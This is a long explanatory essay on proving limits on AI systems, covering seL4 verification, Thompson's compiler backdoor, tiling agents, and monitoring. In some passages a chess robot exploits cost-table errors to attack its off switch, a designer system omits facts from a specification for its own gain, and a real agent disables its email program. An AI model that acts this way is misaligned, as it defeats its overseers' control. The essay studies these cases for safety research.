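At the start, $0 + B = B$, and the budget isn't negative. If a pass examines a position, *used* rises by $c$ and *left* falls by $c$, so the sum remains $B$. The program has already checked that $c$ is no greater than *left*, so *left* can't fall below zero. If the program stops instead, neither number changes. The invariant therefore holds however many passes the program makes, and because *left* is never negative, *used* is never more than $B$. If examining a position always uses at least one unit, the invariant also implies that the program stops after at most $B$ passes.

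Anyone can check this proof in a minute, but thinking of the invariant might take them much longer. The first stage of the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, linked two descriptions of what the kernel does. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *seL4* that 80% of the effort in this stage went into establishing invariants and only 20% into showing that the descriptions correspond.

A computer searching for a proof has a similar problem, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the proof. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about $10^{65}$ strings of 50 symbols, and almost all of them are nonsense. Checking one candidate means reading it once. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a proof into separate parts can greatly shorten the search. If a proof of length $2n$ requires a search through $2^{2n}$ candidates, two independent halves require only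 $2^n + 2^n$. For $n = 20$, that is about two million instead of a trillion. But a person or program still has to find a good place to split the proof.

### Systems with a reason to break their limits

The budget proof assumes that $c$ is the real cost of examining a position. Suppose the program's cost table lists 15 units for one kind of position that really takes 20. With a budget of 100, the program can examine six of these positions before it stops. It records 90 units but uses 120. The proof is still correct, because it is about the costs listed in the table.

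In ordinary use, such positions might be so rare that the mistake hardly matters, but a robot that plays better with more computing time has a reason to look for them. Omohundro's main warning about his own method was that a theorem is only as reliable as the model behind it, and that a system that gains from breaking its limits will try to reach states the model describes wrongly. Cryptographers already have this problem, and he cited research in which one program recovered a secret key from another, supposedly isolated program through hardware they shared.

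This also affects whether the robot attempts a bypass. In the earlier example, the chess robot attacked its off switch only if it expected to succeed more than about 74% of the time. A sound proof keeps the chance of success close to zero as long as the model is accurate. But once the robot has found and tested an error in the model, its estimate may jump to nearly 100%, and the proof then no longer deters it, even though the switch looks the same.

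Omohundro therefore wanted designers to choose goals that make a system "want" to obey its limits, and to prove that it does. For instance, the robot's utility function could count only games it wins within its budget. Extra computing time would then be worthless to it, so it would have no reason to search for the faulty entries in the cost table.

A well-chosen goal isn't enough by itself. A system with the goal of obeying a limit may fail to find actions that do so. It also interprets the limit using its own model of the world, which may differ from its designers'. For example, a robot whose goal is to use only its own computers might come to classify a rented server as its own. A proven limit uses the designers' definition instead. The goal and the proven limit fail in different circumstances, so together they protect better than either alone, although a mistake in the designers' idea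 of what to forbid would affect both.

### Thompson's compiler

Even an accurate model of a program can miss something in the tools that prepare the program to run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an example in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into instructions for the machine. Thompson's altered compiler added a hidden way in when it translated Unix. When it translated the compiler's original source code, it produced a new compiler with the same alterations, including the one that copied them into later compilers.

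After that, nobody needs to keep the altered source code. The source code of both Unix and the compiler is clean, but every new copy of the compiler contains the tricks. Omohundro observed that people could prove the source code of both programs correct and the security hole would still be there. He concluded that designers need proofs at every level of a system.

This could lead to an endless regress, since people use programs to check proofs, and other programs to prepare those programs. Omohundro's answer was to start from the proof checker, which is short enough for people to write and inspect directly for whatever machine they are using, without relying on a compiler. They can then use it to check much longer proofs about compilers, operating systems and applications. Because everything else depends on the checker, Tegmark and Omohundro allow AI to write programs and their proofs, but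 not the checker.

### Only probabilities in physical hardware

A proof checker also runs on a physical machine, and a cosmic ray can change a bit in its memory. A limit either holds or doesn't in a digital model, but Omohundro wrote that designers of a physical device should hope for, at best, a strict bound on the probability that something goes wrong.

Engineers can lower this probability by duplicating parts. The Univac I, an early commercial computer, performed every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. Suppose each unit makes a mistake once in a million calculations, independently of the other. Both will then make a mistake on the same calculation only once in a trillion calculations, and the comparison will still catch the error unless they give the same wrong answer.

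The mistakes may stop being independent if a program is trying to cause them, for instance by making the whole machine overheat. Omohundro warned that a system in conflict with its limits would try to push the hardware away from its normal probabilities. A bound that engineers measure in ordinary use is therefore too optimistic. If $\pi$ stands for a way in which the program could behave, the bound has to cover the worst one:

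$$\max_{\pi} P(\text{limit broken} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon$$

How small $\varepsilon$ must be also depends on the number of machines. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion per hour of operation, a million machines running for a year would still produce up to about nine failures.

Omohundro thought the hardware of 2013 was probably reliable enough for systems that only compute, though his 2011 slides had noted that hardware makers hadn't designed it for accurate formal modeling. He expected systems that act in the physical world to be harder to limit, because their designers have to model much more than a computer.

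### What the seL4 proof covers

The seL4 microkernel shows how far engineers have taken this method with real software. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so an error in it can undo every other protection. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026) estimates in *seL4* that they contain thousands of faults, based on the usual rate of programming errors. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines. It allocates memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and isolates them from each other. Everything else, including file storage and networking, runs outside it as ordinary programs.

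A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a *capability*, a token that identifies the object and specifies what the holder may do with it. The chess robot's designers could give its program capabilities for a fixed amount of memory and none for the network. One version of seL4 can also restrict a program's processor time, for instance to two microseconds out of every ten, which is close to Omohundro's second limit.

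Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification describes. Their proof uses three layers. The top layer specifies what the kernel does, but not how. For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, the top layer allows any program that is ready. The middle layer specifies how the kernel chooses, which is by searching lists of waiting programs in order of priority. The bottom layer is the code itself, written in C. The proof shows that every step in a lower layer matches a step that the layer above allows, so anything proved about the choices in the top layer also holds for the code.

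The proof does not depend on how intelligent an attacker is. In the model, a user program can change the memory it can access in any way, so the result covers correct, faulty and malicious programs. A chess program many times more capable than its designers would still be a user program, so the result would cover it too. Later proofs for some versions of seL4 show that it can also stop programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission, and from taking away one another's resources.

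The team completed the first proof on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", the word its software uses to mark an unproved step. The seL4 Foundation still celebrates that day in its *seL4 News*.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

Klein and colleagues wrote that anyone attacking the seL4 kernel would have to look at the assumptions of its proof. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. The hardware must work as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of low-level code for the Arm version must be correct, and so must the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel.

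The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can pass. The foundation already knows that this is false, because the model leaves out timing. A program might still learn something about another from how long its own operations take. Omohundro's cryptography example has the same kind of gap. In June 2026, Sison was still working on bringing such effects into the proofs (*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, 2026).

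The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, so Thompson's trick would have worked. For some processors, engineers now use a separate set of tools to prove that the machine instructions do what the C code requires. This proof should fail if a compiler inserted a backdoor. The foundation notes that two of these tools provide less assurance than the software used for the main proof.

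A proof also cannot show that the specification captures everything users expect because, as Heiser explains, those expectations are informal. If an operator mistakenly gives the chess program network access, seL4 will let the program use it, as specified.

The project's record supports both the method and Omohundro's warning about models. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years, nobody has found a functional error in code the proof covers, while people have found small defects in every kind of kernel code it doesn't cover. These are the project's own figures, but outsiders have also attacked the system. According to Heiser, the US defense research agency DARPA invited hackers at a 2021 conference to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded.

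A system can fail even when the proof about it holds, as a set of repairs in July 2026 shows. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), two of the flaws affected even versions with a proof. One allowed a program with certain permissions to crash the whole system, and the other allowed some programs to interfere with a stored value belonging to another program. Both were in operations that are assumed to be correct in the proof. The following release included a further audit of such code, and the foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

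The proof is still useful. It ruled out 7,500 lines of code as a place where an attacker could find a mistake, and its list of assumptions showed auditors where to look. But a system trying to escape could use the same list to look for weaknesses.

### What the proof cost

The first seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the kernel itself and the rest into reusable tools and libraries. The proof had 200,000 lines, more than 26 for each line of code it covered. The team found 160 errors in the C code, 144 during the proof and 16 through testing and early use. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar new kernel to take six person-years.

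Heiser reports that the effort of verifying a system grows with the square of the length of its specification, so doubling the length quadruples the work. At that rate, a specification a thousand times as long as seL4's would require 11 million person-years. Engineers can reduce the effort by dividing a system into parts and verifying them separately, although a kernel as small as seL4 has few natural divisions.

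Updating the proof when a system changes also takes a lot of work, which matters for Omohundro's limit on self-improvement. One new function in seL4 took a day to design and write, and less than a week to add to the proof. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on, and the new proof took about a year of work. A machine that has to prove every improvement before adopting it would face the same work, and would improve very slowly if people wrote the proofs. Omohundro's plan therefore depends heavily on AI that can write them.

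### Does undecidability rule out safety proofs?

Some critics argue that nobody could prove an advanced AI safe, even with unlimited effort. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues based this argument on the *halting problem* in their paper *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do something unsafe, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a harmless program $Q$ stops, someone could write a new program that runs $Q$ and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when $Q$ stops, so checking its safety would reveal whether $Q$ stops. Alfonseca and colleagues added that a superintelligent machine should be able to run any program, and concluded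 that nobody can guarantee its safety.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers only need to reason about the particular program they are building. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

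CSER's reply is right, and engineers can go further. They can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof, which spares them from deciding whether every program is safe but means rejecting some harmless ones. They can also run an arbitrary program inside a limit. There is no general way to tell whether $Q$ will ever stop on its own, but it will certainly stop if the machine cuts it off after a million steps. seL4 relies on the same idea, since its proof covers every possible user program and nobody has to predict what any of them will do.

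These limits are much weaker than a guarantee of good behavior. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, focusing on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that engineers can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and that such a program is safe in every sense. Omohundro's first limits fall between these two cases, because the system can be arbitrarily complicated but engineers only have to prove limits on its memory, time and hardware. CSER itself warns that complex programs may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

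### Does a limit without a proof have to be breakable?

Tegmark and Omohundro use another theorem to argue that people need proofs. According to Kurt Gödel's *completeness theorem*, a statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computer has a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

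The theorem supports a weaker claim, that a property with no proof is false in at least one structure that satisfies the axioms. That structure may not be the real machine. Suppose the axioms for the chess program don't specify that the cost table is accurate. Then there is no proof that the program keeps to its real budget, because the axioms also describe machines with faulty tables. If the robot's table happens to be accurate, the robot will still stay within its budget. Engineers can check the table and add the missing fact as an axiom.

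The argument does work if the axioms completely describe a finite machine, including every state and every possible step. Either all the states that the machine can reach are safe, or some sequence of inputs leads to an unsafe one. If they are all safe, a list of those states with a check of each is a proof. This requires the machine to be finite. Gödel's better-known *incompleteness theorem* shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers without a proof.

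But such a list can be impossibly long. A single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. In the lecture *Verification and seL4*, Heiser (2019) named this explosion of states as a weakness of methods that check a system exhaustively. People can often find a short proof instead, as with the budget invariant, but no theorem guarantees that every safe machine has one. So engineers who fail to find a proof can't conclude that the machine is unsafe. An attacker may also fail to find a violation that exists.

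Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument for explicit proofs, which is that a proof people can check for themselves is much harder to fake than other evidence of safety. They accept that a system could in theory be safe without a written proof, but people would then have to rely on test results and their own impressions, and a capable adversary can manipulate both.

A machine can still be unsafe when the proof about it is correct, as with the faulty cost table and the flaws in seL4. More powerful AI can help search for proofs, and checkers can easily confirm them, but neither can establish that a model matches the machine it describes. Engineers have to check that by measuring and testing the actual hardware, and repeat the work when the hardware changes.

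## Building safe systems in stages and stopping harmful ones

A chess program that can't leave its own computers is safe partly because it can do so little, but this also means it can't find weaknesses in a power company's software or catch another machine stealing money. Omohundro wanted future infrastructure to protect people against harmful autonomous systems and to make decisions in line with the best human values. He thought people would probably need powerful autonomous systems to design this infrastructure, even though such systems were also the source of the danger.

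Omohundro's answer was the *Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy*. A half-built stone arch is unstable, so ancient builders first put up a wooden form, laid the stones over it, and removed it once the arch could stand. He proposed developing autonomous technology in a similar way, by building a sequence of provably safe systems and using each one to help construct a more powerful and less limited successor.

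The first systems would have the limits described in the previous section: specified hardware, fixed resources, reliable shutdown and no uncontrolled self-improvement. They would build formal models of human values and of different forms of governance, and search for proofs that a proposed successor is safe. They would pass on these models and proofs, and people could then relax a limit for the successor because a proof would cover what it may do with the extra freedom.

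### One step in the sequence

Suppose, in an invented example, that the first system is a "designer" that runs on ten computers with no network connection and can output only programs and proofs. Its builders want it to design a "buyer", a successor that can order computer parts over the internet. The limit on resources changes from "use these ten computers and nothing else" for the designer to "spend at most \$1,000 a day, and only with the suppliers on this list" for the buyer. The other limits stay the same.

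The builders write the new limit as a specification. The designer writes the buyer's program and searches for a proof that the program never breaks its limits, and the builders run the proof through a checker they wrote themselves. They also look for ways the buyer could satisfy the specification and still do what they meant to prevent. The designer's model of commercial law and custom might help here, for example by showing that some suppliers deliver on credit. The buyer could receive a thousand computers today and pay for them over several years without spending more than \$1,000 in a day. So the specification has to limit debts as well, and the designer needs a new proof.

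The designer may have drives of its own. Omohundro warned in 2008 that a system could get around a barrier by building a separate agent, and in this strategy people ask the designer to build one. The checker will reject a false proof whatever the designer's motives are, but it can't detect what the specification leaves out. A designer that stood to gain from the buyer's extra computers could supply a model of commercial practice that omits credit. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for caution with both superintelligent systems and the systems that help create them.

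Omohundro hoped to reach powerful systems "without significant risk along the development path". That requires very low risk at each stage, because the risks accumulate. If each of ten stages carried a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. Keeping the total below 1% would require a risk of about one in a thousand at each stage.

### Writing values down

Human values are much harder to state formally than a daily budget. Omohundro noted that positive psychology, the study of human strengths and virtues, had existed as a formal field only since 1998, and he expected that formalizing those virtues would take much more study. In 2015, he acknowledged that safety is harder to specify for systems that engage directly with the world, and he left his approaches to that problem for later.

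Suppose the buyer must not deceive suppliers. If the specification forbids false statements, the buyer can still truthfully say that a competitor has offered a lower price, without mentioning that the offer was for a cheaper part. If the specification forbids any message that leaves a supplier with a false belief, the proof needs a model of what suppliers will believe. The checker can confirm that the program follows a given model of honesty, but people have to judge whether that model describes honesty, and they may disagree.

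Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real AGI will never stray far from its initial goal. Goertzel suspects that such a proof is possible only for an imaginary design that needs an infeasible amount of computing, and he adds that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. This last worry seems remote compared with ordinary mistakes such as forgetting about credit, but his main doubt applies directly to the later stages.

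Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a less demanding kind of proof. Even if nobody understands how an AI system works, people can require it to prove that each action it recommends is safe. The buyer would attach a proof to every order showing that its spending and debts will stay within their limits. People wouldn't have to predict years of the buyer's behavior, but they would still need an accurate model of what each order does.

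### Trusting a more capable successor

At later stages the successor will approve changes and design further systems itself, so its predecessor has to decide whether to trust those choices without knowing what they will be. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them has no motive to change them. The properties then repeat from one version to the next, like tiles on a floor.

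Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that act only on proofs, and ran into a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose the designer and its successor use the same logic, and the successor may take any action that it can prove safe. Let $p$ be the statement that a certain action is safe, and write $\Box p$ for "this logic contains a proof of $p$". To approve the successor in advance, the designer has to prove, for every action the successor might consider,

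$$\Box p \rightarrow p$$

To trust a successor that uses the same logic, a designer has to prove that if there is a proof that an action is safe, then the action is safe. Löb's theorem states that a logic strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove $\Box p \rightarrow p$ (if $p$ is provable, then $p$ is true) only if it can also prove $p$. So a designer that could give this guarantee for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including obviously dangerous ones. It can give the guarantee for a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation would have less power to reason than the one before, and Omohundro's strategy needs each generation to have more.

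The theorem doesn't block the strategy as long as people remain involved between the stages. When the designer hands over a finished program and a finished proof, the checker examines only that proof, so nobody needs a guarantee about every proof that some system may find later. People must still believe that the logic is sound, but they don't have to prove it within the logic. The difficulty returns if people let a system approve its successor's future decisions without them, which will be tempting if the stages follow one another quickly.

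Agents can sometimes avoid the difficulty in restricted settings. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes one kind of environment in which certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves. The agent must be able to prove that its environment has some convenient properties, which might be hard for a system that trades with real suppliers.

Demski and colleagues study agents that maximize expected utility instead of relying on proofs. In their simplest theorem, an agent chooses its entire policy in one decision, including its response to everything it might observe. For any policy in which the agent modifies itself, another policy produces the same outward behavior without modification. If the agent's utility depends only on outward behavior, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. As Demski and colleagues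 point out, this involves very little trust, because the agent has already worked out everything its later self will do. A designer can't work out in advance everything that a successor more capable than itself will do.

An agent that makes each decision separately is more realistic, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self presses red, pressing red is worth an expected $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ dollars and pressing green $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. So it presses red, and its other self may do the same for the same reason. An agent with this weakness has a motive to change how it makes decisions.

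Their theorem for separate decisions therefore assumes that such traps don't occur. Demski and colleagues call this a bold and unjustifiable assumption, and think that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice. Few people are working on them. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else from the earlier research who was still studying tiling, and that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He still thought designers should want safety precautions that a system would choose to keep, even if they don't plan to let it modify itself. He wrote that designers are effectively in a fight with a system that would remove its constraints given the chance.

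### AI systems that already help to build AI

Developers already use AI systems to build other AI systems, mostly without proofs. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) draws on an essay by Anthropic to describe how this practice developed. Before 2023, people wrote all the code. Then chatbots helped them, coding agents began to work on their own, and agents now delegate tasks to other agents. Language models also train on data they produced themselves, and some systems have discovered algorithms that are used in the infrastructure for AI development.

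Some coding agents edit their own code and produce a family tree of modified versions. Their developers usually extend the branches that score best on programming tests, assuming these will lead to the best later versions. This method resembles scaffolding, with a test in place of the proof. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between a version's test score and its potential for further improvement. If the test is an unreliable guide to how well a version's descendants will program, it is probably an even worse guide to whether they will stay within limits that nobody tested.

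Omohundro also expected AI to be very helpful in making computing secure, if people first built a trustworthy foundation for it. He described the technology of 2015 as "woefully buggy, insecure, and sloppy". Developers have largely started using AI helpers before laying that foundation. Demski's current research is closer to this situation. He uses one idealized reasoner to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another for progress by AI, and asks when one should trust the other, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring program MATS.

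Careful builders also have rivals. In slides from 2014, Omohundro listed arms races in war, hacking, business and investment. He quoted a prediction from a US Air Force report that highly autonomous systems would act faster than opponents who depend on human planning and decisions. Hibbard (2014) warned that safety constraints on competing systems may be hard to enforce. If each stage takes a year and a rival can build an unlimited system in three years, careful builders have time for only three stages before it appears. They need to slow the rival down or be able to stop its system.

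### Seven kinds of harmful system

Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, sorted harmful systems into seven classes, from bad to worse.

| Class | Why it causes harm |
|---|---|
| Sloppy | Its builders meant it to be safe but designed it incorrectly |
| Simplistic | Its builders intended no harm, but its goal has harmful consequences |
| Greedy | Its goal rewards controlling as much matter and free energy as possible |
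| Destructive | Its goal rewards using up free energy as fast as possible |
| Murderous | Its goal rewards destroying other systems |
| Sadistic | Its goal rewards thwarting the goals of other systems |
| Sadoprolific | Its goal rewards creating as many other systems as possible and thwarting them |

The chess robot belongs to the simplistic class. *Agents of Chaos* reports eleven case studies of recent AI agents that caused milder unintended harm. One agent was trying to keep information confidential. Because it had no tool for deleting emails, it disabled its entire email program, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

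Omohundro thought that people would find harmful systems easier to design than safe ones, because most simple utility functions lead to harmful behavior. Once designs for powerful systems are widely available, someone could turn a safe system into a harmful one by making a small change to its utility function. For example, if $U_j$ is the utility of person $j$, a benevolent system might maximize the first of these sums and a sadistic one the second:

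$$\sum_j U_j \qquad\qquad -\sum_j U_j$$

The sadistic system would also need to know what people value, and the scaffolding strategy would produce this knowledge in the form of models of human values. Publishing the models would let people check them for mistakes, but it would also make them available to anyone who wanted to reverse the sign and build a system that works against those values. Reversing the values is harder in today's language models, which have no separate utility function to edit, so someone would have to retrain them.

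### Stopping a system before it grows

People can prevent a harmful system from being created, detect and stop it early in its deployment, or stop it after it has gained significant resources. Omohundro compared the task to fighting forest fires. A forest stores energy that a fire consumes. Firefighters can put out a small fire quite easily but may be unable to contain a large one.

He also thought that a safe system would need more resources than a harmful one just to match it, because the harmful system doesn't have to respect any limits and so can act more aggressively and use its resources more efficiently. Suppose a safe system gets only a fraction $e$ as much power from each computer as a harmful one, and needs $m$ times the harmful system's power to stop it. The safe system then needs $m/e$ times as many computers. If $m$ is 3 and $e$ is one half, it needs six times as many.

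An enforcer with 1,000 computers would have to act before the harmful system controlled about 167. If the harmful system started with one computer and doubled its number every week, the enforcer would have a little over seven weeks. Halving the enforcer's efficiency would shorten that by one week, and so would noticing the harmful system a week late. In this invented case, early detection is well worth a large loss of efficiency.

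Comparing systems computer by computer also leaves out some disadvantages of being harmful. A harmful system in hiding can't openly rent a data center or ask the police for help. Law-abiding people and systems would start with nearly all the world's computers, though they would have to act together to make use of them.

### How much stronger the enforcer must be

Omohundro wanted to find $m$ by studying conflict between machines as a physics problem, limited only by the matter and energy each side controls. To estimate what a small amount of matter could do, he used the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a computer one millimeter across that would perform $10^{19}$ calculations a second while giving off a kilowatt of heat. Nobody has built such a machine, so the figure applies only to a possible future opponent.

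A machine working in peace would pack its parts close together to save time and energy. Omohundro expected it to spread out and act unpredictably in a conflict, so that its opponent would use up resources watching it. An attacker with a large enough advantage could assign a stronger force to each small part of the defender and defeat them all. With a smaller advantage, it might be unable to finish off the defender for a long time. He left open how large the advantage has to be, and thought people would need to know this before they could be confident of stopping harmful systems.

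Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a reason to doubt that any single number will do. They examined what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. One of their models concerns *zero days*, software flaws that attackers have found but defenders haven't. A system has $N$ flaws, and each side finds one flaw for each unit of effort, independently of the other, until it has found them all. If the attacker's effort is $A$ and the defender's is $D$, both at most $N$, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

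$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws, the model gives the following results.

| Defender's effort | Zero days if the attacker makes the same effort | Attacker's effort needed for one zero day | Attacker's effort as a multiple of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.11 |
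| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough | None |

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into finding flaws, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides seldom find the same flaws. As effort keeps growing, the defender eventually finds most of the flaws, leaving few to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a large enough defending army leaves no weak point along the border. They also note that different automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favor the defender. A defender who adds new flaws faster than it finds old ones won't reach the point where few remain, which is the last row of the table.

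Missile defense probably doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and a missile that gets through has a 50% chance of hitting a ship. With ten missiles and ten interceptors, two missiles get through on average and one hits. With a hundred of each, ten hit on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to block every path, since the interceptors would get in one another's way.

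These results could help either side in Omohundro's conflict, because both may attack and both may need to defend themselves. A harmful system might break into a hospital's computers, and an enforcer might break into the harmful system to stop it. A thorough search for flaws can protect the hospital, but a large harmful system could search its own software just as thoroughly and become very hard to stop by hacking.

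Encryption gives the defender an even greater advantage. In his 2014 slides, Omohundro put the computing capacity of the visible universe at $10^{122}$ operations and concluded that even if all of it were a quantum computer, it couldn't search 500 bits. A 500-bit key has about $10^{150}$ possible values, so he is right about an attacker who tries them one at a time. But Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, needs only about the square root of that number, or $10^{75}$ operations, which is well within the universe's capacity. Searching for a 1,000-bit key would exceed that capacity even with Grover's algorithm, and using one takes the defender little extra computation, though harmful systems can use long keys too.

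Having an enforcer with only a moderate advantage could itself be harmful. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense is much easier than attack, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because they need many weapons to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are large. If attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. The model is about states, not police, but a long struggle between an enforcer and a system it can't quite defeat would do similar harm.

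Omohundro thought negotiations were much more likely to succeed if the enforcers could win a fight. He expected the worst classes of system to be especially hard to contain, because they have no positive goals that anyone could offer to satisfy. He credited Bostrom with the idea for a possible bargain. A destructive system that thinks it has a 30% chance of surviving long enough to destroy everything would do better by its own standards to accept a guarantee that it can destroy half and leave the rest as a protected zone. A new agent would then replace both parties, following one party's goal inside the zone and the other's outside it. Omohundro warned that the changeover would be very dangerous and offer many chances for deception, and he suggested formal proofs to assure each party that the other would keep the agreement. Even if the bargain worked, people would lose half of everything,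 which is a strong argument for stopping such a system earlier.

An enforcer able to defeat any harmful system might also be able to defeat the people in charge of it, so it would need proven limits at least as much as the systems it polices do.

### Surveillance with provable privacy

Stopping harmful systems early requires detecting them. Omohundro thought this suggested "the need for pervasive surveillance", which people would have to balance against the desire for freedom. He hoped that intelligent systems would make a compromise possible, with monitoring that would detect only precisely specified kinds of dangerous behavior and provably keep everything else private.

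Machines would have to do most of the monitoring. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, expected that people could no more monitor AI systems' decisions than they can check all the arithmetic computers do today. Automated monitoring could help privacy, since no official would need to read anyone's records unless a machine raised an alarm.

In the 2014 slides, Omohundro listed cryptographic methods that could support such monitoring. One is *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. Suppose three companies rent computers to the same customer and want to know its total, in case it is splitting a dangerous project among them. The total is less than 100. Each company splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it when only the last two digits of the sum are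 kept. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two companies.

| | Computers rented out | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20 | 55 | 81 | 84 |
| Company B | 30 | 12 | 47 | 71 |
| Company C | 40 | 63 | 5 | 72 |
| Last two digits of the sum | | 30 | 33 | 27 |

Each company adds up the parts it holds and announces the last two digits. The three announced numbers, 30, 33 and 27, add up to 90, which is the right total. Company A has seen only 12 and 63 from the others, and it can't tell from either number how many computers they rent out. But two companies could still pool their figures and subtract them from the total to find the third company's figure. A more elaborate version would reveal only whether the total is above an agreed limit.

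Another method on the list is the *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a company could prove that no job in its records used more than a certain amount of computing time, while keeping the records secret. The proof covers only the records, so the company also has to show that they accurately reflect what its machines did.

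These techniques address only part of the civil-liberties objection. They can prove that a monitor follows its rule, but they don't determine who writes the rule. A government could add planning a protest to the list of dangerous behavior, and the monitor would then reveal protest plans while keeping anything not on the list private. People could insist on a public rule that officials can't change in secret, but harmful systems could then read the rule and learn exactly what to avoid doing.

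Innocent people would also lose some privacy through false alarms. Suppose ten out of ten million systems are harmful, and the monitor detects 99% of them but wrongly flags one harmless system in a thousand. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms and about ten correct ones. Investigators who open the records behind every alarm will expose about a thousand innocent owners for each harmful system they find. If they open fewer, they may miss some of the harmful systems.

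The monitoring also has to cover every computer that a harmful system could use, so people would lose the freedom to run a powerful computer unmonitored, however well the mathematics protected their data. Even then, a harmful system could break into an approved computer and falsify its reports without the owner noticing, so monitoring works only if the computers are hard to take over.

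## Hardening the software that society runs on

Omohundro's proposed monitoring would depend on computers that he considered unreliable. In *Today's infrastructure is vulnerable*, Omohundro (2013) listed three disasters that he traced to software errors. In June 1996, a \$500 million Ariane 5 rocket exploded shortly after takeoff when its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. In November 2000, a program miscalculated the radiation doses of 28 patients at a cancer institute in Panama City, and at least eight of them died as a result. In August 2003, the largest blackout in US history affected 50 million people and cost \$6 billion. He attributed it to a *race condition* in General Electric's alarm software.

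A race condition occurs when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time, and the result depends on which acts first. For example, two bank clerks each read a balance of \$100, add a separate \$10 deposit and write down \$110. The account should contain \$120, but one deposit has been lost. If the clerks seldom work at the same moment, a tester may never see this error.

Omohundro also blamed programming languages. The most popular one in 2012 was C, which can let a program write to the wrong part of memory without warning. He thought Java, C++, C# and PHP were somewhat better, but they also had plenty of errors and security problems.

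The accidents Omohundro cites are poor evidence against C. Programmers wrote the Ariane software in Ada, and Ada's built-in checks detected that a number was too large, but nobody had written code to handle that case, so the guidance computers shut down. The code came from the earlier Ariane 4, whose flight path had kept the number small enough. The 2003 blackout began with power lines touching trees, and a failed alarm kept the operators from noticing in time.

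### Bugs and breaches

Omohundro distinguished bugs, which are unintended harmful behaviors of a program, from security breaches. Better development and testing can remove many bugs. He considered breaches a harder problem because they come from people looking for weaknesses.

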